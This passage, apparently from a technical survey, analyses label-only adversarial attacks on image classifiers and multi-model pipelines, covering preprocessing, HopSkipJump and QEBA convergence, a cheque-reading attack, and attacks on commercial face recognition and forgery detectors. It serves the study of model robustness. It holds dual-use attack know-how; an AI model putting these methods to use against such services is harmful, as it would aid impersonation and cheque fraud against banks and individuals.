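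For resizing, QEBA's design probably explains why more queries didn't help. The unaware version did best with a very coarse grid, 32 times smaller than the image in each direction. Noise from such a grid changes large patches of neighbouring pixels together, so it can't be confined to the one pixel in 21 that the preprocessor keeps. For noise this smooth, the distance on the large image is always about 4.57 times the distance on the small one, however many queries are used. HopSkipJump searches all the pixels separately and could in principle remove the useless noise, but 50,000 queries would be far too few for an image with more than three million values. The experiment therefore shows a limit of QEBA but doesn't prove that every unaware label-only attack would stop improving.

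Knowing the preprocessor reduced perturbation size more than choosing a better attack did. On nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 pixels, the distances for tuned attacks that ignored the resizing ranged from 16.5 for HopSkipJump to 24.8 for Sign-OPT, a factor of 1.5. Taking the resizing into account lowered each distance by a factor of more than 4. Better settings also lowered Boundary Attack's distance from 45.4 to 21.2, below the 28.5 of HopSkipJump at its default settings.

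Real systems often apply several preprocessors in a row. Sitawarin and colleagues tested three such chains with targeted QEBA:

| Chain | Unaware attack, l2 | Unaware attack, levels | Aware attack, l2 | Aware attack, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, 8-bit quantisation | 122.4 | 18 | 97.9 | 14 |
| Resize 1024 to 256, crop to 224, JPEG quality 60 | 283.1 | 41 | 153.7 | 22 |
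| Resize 512 to 224, 6-bit quantisation | 89.8 | 26 | 49.0 | 14 |

These increases are only partly due to image size. With resizing alone, QEBA's noise was about 13 levels when the attacker didn't know about the resizing, so adding a crop and JPEG compression roughly tripled the visible noise. Attackers who knew the full chain reduced that noise by nearly half. This knowledge helps less than it does with resizing alone because the attacker can't bypass a chain that includes rounding or JPEG, and has to treat it as one complicated preprocessor.

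The effect also appears on models other than ResNet-18. On EfficientNetV2-Tiny with nearest-neighbour resizing from 1024 to 288 pixels, the aware version of targeted QEBA reduced the distance from 134.2 to 32.3. On DeiT3-Small, a transformer, with JPEG compression at quality 60, it reduced the distance from 95.9 to 48.1.

### Preprocessing an image after the attack

In all these experiments, the attacker received labels from the complete pipeline, so the adversarial examples fooled that pipeline but needed more noise because of the preprocessor. If someone instead compresses or filters a finished adversarial example, its noise stays within the original limit, but the classifier may no longer mislabel it.

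Label-only minimum-norm attacks are especially vulnerable to such preprocessing because they stop just past the decision boundary. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) tested bit reduction, median smoothing and JPEG filtering as defences against attacks that lack access to the model's internals. Even weak filter settings made most of the attacks ineffective, which the paper attributes to the images' closeness to the boundary. An attacker can move the image further past the boundary to help it withstand filtering, but this adds noise.

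Coarse noise survives compression better than fine noise. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) used four score-based attacks to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs, then compressed the results with JPEG. An image counted as surviving if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label fell by less than 0.05. Only 2.0% of images from SimBA survived, and 1.3% from its frequency-based version. The rate was 15.3% for Square, which changes large squares of pixels, and 18.7% for ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, which blurs its estimated gradients. Most images failed the test even though the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1, or about 25 levels. All four attacks need confidence scores, so these rates don't apply directly to label-only attacks.

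Even a white-box attack can fail if it ignores the preprocessor. *FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) made white-box adversarial examples of traffic signs and then averaged each pixel with its neighbours before classification. The smoothing cancelled the intended misclassifications, although very strong smoothing also damaged the features the network needed. *MissClick* (2026) found a similar effect on models that locate buttons and other targets in screenshots. On one of these models, OS-Atlas, JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the attack's success rate from 75% to below 21%, while accuracy on unaltered screenshots fell from 84% to between 79% and 81%. The paper warns that these results do not show how well an attack optimised through the preprocessing would work.

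A white-box attacker who knows the preprocessor can include it in the gradient computation. If the attacker doesn't know it, one option is to average the loss over several candidates. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) does this for systems that crop and resize a face before recognising it. At each step, the attack averages a substitute model's loss over randomly chosen face croppers and resizing methods, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any one of them.

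## Systems of several models

Many deployed systems pass an image through several learned models in turn. For example, one model finds a face or a line of text in a photograph, and another identifies the person or reads the text. A system that applies model h1 and then model h2 to an image x computes h2(h1(x)). A label-only attack needs no copy of either model and can treat the whole system as a single classifier.

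However, h1 may make discrete choices. A model that crops a picture has to pick whole pixel coordinates, so a tiny change to the picture can shift the crop by a pixel or move it somewhere else. The second model then receives a very different input. Rounding and JPEG compression also produce jumps, but each of those jumps changes one pixel value or one frequency by a single step. When a crop around black handwriting on white paper shifts by one pixel, the values along the edges of the strokes can change by up to 255 levels.

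### Which of HopSkipJump's assumptions fail

The theory behind HopSkipJump assumes that the margin S, which is positive when the system outputs a label the attacker wants, changes smoothly with the input. In a pipeline that crops the input before passing it to a second model, S is as smooth as the second model's margin while the crop stays in place, but it jumps when the crop moves.

The convergence theorem by Chen and colleagues requires S to be twice differentiable, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate, at every point no further from the original image than the starting image is. A single jump in that region violates the assumption, and the region is large because the attack starts from a very different image. S can also jump from −0.4 to 0.3 without equaling zero, so the label switches at a point off the boundary S = 0.

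The theorem on the gradient estimate requires smoothness only near the boundary point, so it still holds where the label switches while the crop stays fixed. It doesn't apply where the label switches because the crop moved, but the estimate uses only labels, so it can still work there if the boundary is nearly flat. The binary search needs only two images with different labels. Both points are consistent with HopSkipJump's success against the random forest described earlier, whose output changes only in jumps.

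Corners in the decision boundary are a bigger problem. Suppose an input has two values, the original is (0, 0), and h1 chooses one crop if the first value is below 1 and another otherwise. The label is wrong if the second value exceeds 3 with the first crop, or 1 with the other. The smallest perturbation leads to the corner at (1, 1) and has length 1.41.

From the boundary point (1, 2), at a distance of 2.24, three HopSkipJump iterations with exact directions reach distances of 1.90, 1.76 and 1.71. The attack alternates between the two edges that meet at the corner. The final distance is still 21% above the minimum, whereas on the flat boundary in the earlier example the attack came within 7% after two iterations. If the attack starts at (0.5, 4), its crop never changes, so it converges to (0, 3), which is 2.1 times as far away as the corner.

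A white-box attacker would have similar trouble, because the gradient at (0, 3) points straight up and contains no information about the other crop. Discrete choices in h1 can therefore make both attacks stop far from the minimum without necessarily widening the gap between label-only and white-box noise.

### A cheque reader attacked from labels alone

*Keep on Swimming* (Collado and Stangl, 2024) tested HopSkipJump on a two-model pipeline that reads the amount on a cheque. The first model, CRAFT, finds the text in the image and crops out the amount in numerals. The second, a Microsoft handwriting-recognition model, turns the crop into characters. The goal was to make the system read a different amount chosen by the attacker, and the experiments used only cheques on which CRAFT had found the amount correctly.

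This goal is demanding even for a targeted attack. There are 100,000 possible amounts from 0.00 to 999.99, compared with 1,000 labels in ImageNet, and the attack has to make the system read every character of the chosen amount.

HopSkipJump made the system return the target amount, but the noise was so strong that Collado and Stangl didn't count the result as an adversarial example for human viewers. The evidence is one image in an appendix, showing a cheque for 25.86 that the system reads as 100.00. They don't report the distance, the number of queries, the attack's settings or the number of cheques they tried.

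The result therefore can't show how little noise a label-only attack could reach on this system, or that jumps in the crop caused the failure. Slow convergence on a large image would be enough to explain it. If the cheque is a colour image of 1,000 by 450 pixels (1.35 million values), HopSkipJump would need about 707,000 labels at a single boundary point to estimate the gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the true one, according to the formula for its gradient estimate. That is nine times as many as for an ImageNet photograph, and even on ImageNet, HopSkipJump hadn't converged after 25,000 queries.

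Most of those 1.35 million values probably have little effect on the amount the system reads. The attack uses queries on them anyway, as it does on pixels that a resizing step discards. If the attacker changed only a region of 200 by 50 pixels around the amount, the attack would need about 15,700 labels for the same accuracy. Collado and Stangl didn't report a label-only attack restricted to such a region, so it is an open question whether one would produce acceptable noise.

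### Gradients for the second model only

After HopSkipJump failed, Collado and Stangl considered an attacker with partial access, who can query h1 and see its crop but has no substitute for it. For h2, the attacker has gradients from either h2 itself or a substitute. They argue that this is realistic because the last model in a system is often an open model or similar to one, while copying the first may take too many queries or too much computation.

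They compared three methods on 20 attacks each. All three use "I See Dead People", an attack on image-to-text models that needs the gradients of the image encoder but not those of the text decoder. The simplest method attacks the crop on its own and pastes it back into the cheque. The crop-robust method averages gradients over ten random crops that all contain the amount, so that the noise still works if the crop shifts. The last is their own method, Keep on Swimming:

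| Method | Success rate | Edits from target, attacked crop | Edits from target, whole cheque | Mean squared error | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the crop alone | 5% | 0.7 | 4.8 | 0.39 | 50 s |
| Crop-robust attack | 25% | 0.85 | 2.25 | 0.53 | 375 s |
| Keep on Swimming | 80% | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.48 | 85 s |

An edit is the insertion, deletion or replacement of one character. The first row shows how much the cropping model disrupts the attack. The text model's output was on average less than one edit from the target when the model received the attacked crop directly, but almost five edits away when the same crop went through the whole system as part of the cheque.

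Keep on Swimming deals with this by checking the crop during the attack:

1. Run h1 on the cheque and take the crop it returns.
2. Take a fixed number of gradient steps on the crop, towards the target amount.
3. Paste the changed crop back into the cheque and run the whole system.
4. Stop if the system reads the target amount. If it doesn't and the crop is still in the same place, take more gradient steps. If the crop has moved, continue from the new one.

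Each new crop comes from the altered cheque, so it keeps any earlier noise inside its borders. Unlike the crop-robust method, which relies on a guess about how the crops are likely to vary, this method doesn't require the attacker to know how h1 chooses them. It does require the attacker to put the output of h1 back into the original input, which is easy for a crop but may be impossible if h1 turns the picture into something else.

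The edit counts also suggest that Keep on Swimming's four failures happened because the system cropped the cheque differently. An average of 1.1 edits over 20 attacks makes 22 edits in total, all from the four failures, which averaged 5.5 each. When the text model was given the attacked crops directly, its outputs differed from the target text by only one edit in total across all 20, so the noise fooled it almost every time.

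Twenty attacks are a small sample, so Keep on Swimming's success rate of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 58% and 92% at 95% confidence. For the crop-robust attack's 5 out of 20, the range is about 11% to 47%. The ranges don't overlap, so Keep on Swimming is probably better on this system, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Results could also differ with another pair of models, which these ranges don't account for.

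The noise figures are harder to interpret because Collado and Stangl don't state the pixel scale. If values ran from 0 to 1, an error of 0.48 would be a root-mean-square change of 177 levels, which would ruin the cheque. A scale of 0 to 255 is more plausible, and the change would then be about 0.7 levels, averaged over the whole picture. If all the noise were in a 200 by 50 pixel region of a 1,000 by 450 pixel cheque, the change there would be about 4.6 levels.

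These averages also include failed attacks, where low noise means little, since an attack that leaves the cheque unchanged has zero error but never succeeds. The crop-only attack has the lowest average in the table, 0.39, but it failed 19 times out of 20, so that figure comes mostly from noise that didn't work. Failures can also raise an average, because an attack that keeps missing its target may add noise until it reaches its limit. Collado and Stangl report that Keep on Swimming's perturbations are 9.4% smaller than the crop-robust attack's, which would be about 5% smaller in l2 distance. A fair comparison would use only cheques on which both methods succeeded.

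None of the three methods is label-only or has gradients for the whole system. The study also gives no distance for HopSkipJump, so it can't provide the ratio of label-only to gradient-based noise that the earlier comparisons gave for single classifiers.

### What a label-only attack on a pipeline needs

The cheque study and tests on other systems suggest five conditions for a successful attack. The attacker must see the final output, start from an input that already produces the wanted output, and be able to make enough queries. The first model must not remove the attacker's changes, and the noise limit must be high enough.

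A system's final output is often visible even when everything else is hidden. Li and colleagues, who introduced QEBA, note that commercial face recognition services typically give developers a confidence score. Someone who uses such a service to log in on a phone sees only whether the login worked, which is enough for a label-only attack.

A pipeline can also stop early, for example because h1 finds no face. This helps an attacker who wants to avoid recognition, since defeating either the detection or the comparison step is enough, but an attacker who wants to match a particular person has to get through both. In one test, Li and colleagues attacked only the detection step of a Microsoft Azure service that first detects faces and then compares them. They started from a picture of a cat and moved towards a photograph of a woman while the service still found no face.

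Finding a starting input can be harder than it is for a single classifier. *Exploring Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Face Forgery Detection* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies models that label a face as real or fake. The attacker wants a fake face to be labeled real. Random noise, the usual starting input, doesn't work because the detectors tend to treat noise as a sign of manipulation. When started from noise, HopSkipJump, SignFlip and RayS had success rates close to zero.

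A photograph of a real face can serve as the starting image, though it can leave visible traces in the result. HopSkipJump succeeded on 18% to 100% of images, depending on the detector and dataset, with 10,000 queries, an l-infinity limit of 0.05, and real faces as starting images where the attack allowed it. In most of these tests, the median successful attack took about 190 queries, enough for roughly one iteration, which suggests that many fake faces were very close to the decision boundary. The images were already cropped, so the attack couldn't disturb the face detection.

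RayS succeeded on every image in most of the offline tests, but it never succeeded when Chen, Li and colleagues tested a commercial forgery detection service on 100 images. Its starting perturbation turned the picture black, so the service detected no face and returned no answer. The failure therefore came from the face detection step that runs before the forgery detector.

Their own attack starts from a real face and adjusts it using the gradients of a face recognition model. This reduced the average number of queries from 58 to 27 on a ResNet-50, but only from 168 to 160 on a vision transformer. The attack isn't purely label-only because the adjustment relies on a substitute model, though one trained for a different task.

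Changes also have to survive the first model throughout the attack. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) measures how much this matters for noise that people add to photographs to protect themselves from face recognition. It uses transfer attacks, so the results concern survival rather than label-only search. Accounting for face detection and alignment raised the success rate of one attack, a version of BIM with momentum and a limit of 16 levels, from 24.4% to 74.6%. For a second attack, the rate rose from 86.0% to 98.2%, and randomly rescaling the image while optimising the noise was enough for half of that gain. An attacker may therefore get part of the benefit without knowing exactly how the first model aligns a face.

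A label-only attacker who queries the complete system gets this information automatically, because a change that doesn't survive h1 doesn't produce the wanted output. But a failed query reveals only that the attack failed, not which model was responsible. The attacker in *Keep on Swimming* could see the crop and so knew when the crop had moved.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on how many dimensions the attack searches. Li and colleagues tested a second commercial service, Face++, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. They started from a picture of a man and moved it towards a picture of a woman, with the constraint that Face++ still matched the result to the man. After more than 6,000 queries, HopSkipJump's image still contained two pairs of eyes, and its distance from the picture of the woman had barely fallen. QEBA, which searches fewer dimensions, produced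 smoother and smaller perturbations. The test used only one pair of images, but its result resembles the cheque result, where HopSkipJump also reached the wanted output and left obvious noise.

Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) also reduced the search space in their evolutionary attack, which they report succeeded against a real-world face recognition system (*Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*). Services can make any of these attacks harder by monitoring for large numbers of similar queries.

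A high success rate means little if the noise limit is loose. With at most 1,000 queries to the commercial forgery detector, SignFlip succeeded on 40% of images at a limit of about 16 levels and on 74% at about 32. Both limits are far above the noise that white-box attacks need on an undefended classifier.

Speech systems show the same dependence on the limit. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) introduces Occam, a label-only attack on speech and speaker recognition services. Occam treats the task as a discontinuous optimisation problem and splits it into smaller problems that it solves together, so it doesn't rely on the smoothness that HopSkipJump's theorems assume. It succeeded every time, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14.23 decibels, which means the noise has about 19% of the root-mean-square amplitude of the speech.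 This can't be compared with a pixel distance, because people perceive noise differently in speech and in pictures.

### When several models have to be fooled

Some systems use one model to check another. An attacker then has to find a perturbation that fools both, which can require a larger one than fooling either alone. Suppose both decision boundaries are flat, and the input is at a distance of 1 from the main model's boundary and 2 from the checking model's. If the shortest paths to the two boundaries point the same way, a perturbation of length 2 fools both models. If they are perpendicular, the attacker needs a length of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. If they point in opposite directions, no perturbation fools both.

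A white-box attacker faces the same minimum perturbation. But when the two boundaries are perpendicular, the nearest solution is at the corner where they meet, and HopSkipJump approaches corners slowly. A second model could therefore increase the perturbations of both attacks and still widen the label-only attack's disadvantage when the query budget is limited.

The face forgery study has an example of two requirements that conflict. A fake face is useful to an impostor only if the forgery detector accepts it as real and a recognition service still matches it to the right person. Chen, Li and colleagues report both rates for the commercial services. The recognition rates correspond to whole numbers of images only if they are shares of all 100 images, which gives:

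| Attack | Noise limit | Passed forgery detection | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignFlip | 0.062 | 40 | 21 |
| SignFlip | 0.125 | 74 | 24 |
| Their own attack | 0.062 | 66 | 38 |
| Their own attack | 0.125 | 75 | 27 |

Doubling the noise limit made the paper's own attack less successful overall against a system that combines forgery detection with face recognition. The attack passed forgery detection more often, but the number of images that passed both tests fell from 38 to 27. The attack stops as soon as its noise is within the limit, so a looser limit leaves more noise in the face and makes the recognition service less likely to match it.

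Bank software uses a similar check when it reads a cheque's amount in both numerals and words. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020) describes an attack on licensed software of this kind from companies that supply major US banks. The attack counted as successful only if the software misread both amounts as the same wrong amount, which happened on 19 of 111 cheques. It used the software's confidence scores, so a label-only attack would have had less information. Collado and Stangl's system read only the numerals, so their 80% success rate can't be assumed for systems that compare the two amounts.

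Models used for checking can also examine different properties of the same object. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that combines a road sign classifier with weaker models that recognise features such as shape and content. Logical rules connect the models' outputs. For example, a stop sign must be an octagon, so a "stop sign" label on a rectangular sign counts as evidence of an error. The system gives each model and rule a weight and returns the most probable answer.

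Against white-box l-infinity noise of up to 8 levels, the classifier alone was right on 43.1% of images and the combined system on 71.8%. At 32 levels, the figures were 3.6% and 26.1%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, from 99.4% to 98.3%. These attacks used the main classifier's gradients and didn't try to fool the other models, so the results show how well the system recovers from an error in one part, not how much noise it would take to fool the whole system.

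Gürel and colleagues also prove that the system becomes more reliable as it gains checking models. In a simplified case with n models of each of two types, the accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α and ε are the rates at which a checking model gives a correct and a false signal. With n = 10 and α − ε = 0.5, the bound is 99.3%. The proof assumes that the models make their errors independently once the true label is known. This is reasonable for noise aimed at the main classifier alone, but an attacker who sees the system's final answer can search for noise that makes several models fail together. For attackers without access to the internals, Gürel and colleagues trained substitutes for the classifier or the whole system, which again makes these transfer attacks. A label-only attack on the complete system would be a more direct test of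 the independence assumption.

Work on language model cascades, in which a small model answers first and a decision module may pass the question on to a larger one, doesn't fill this gap. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) define black-box access to include attackers who see only a cascade's outputs, but in their black-box experiments they optimised text on one cascade and applied it unchanged to others, without using the target's answers to improve it. A label-only result for such a cascade would still not be comparable with the distances in this section, because the attack adds words to a question and pixel norms can't measure the size of that change.
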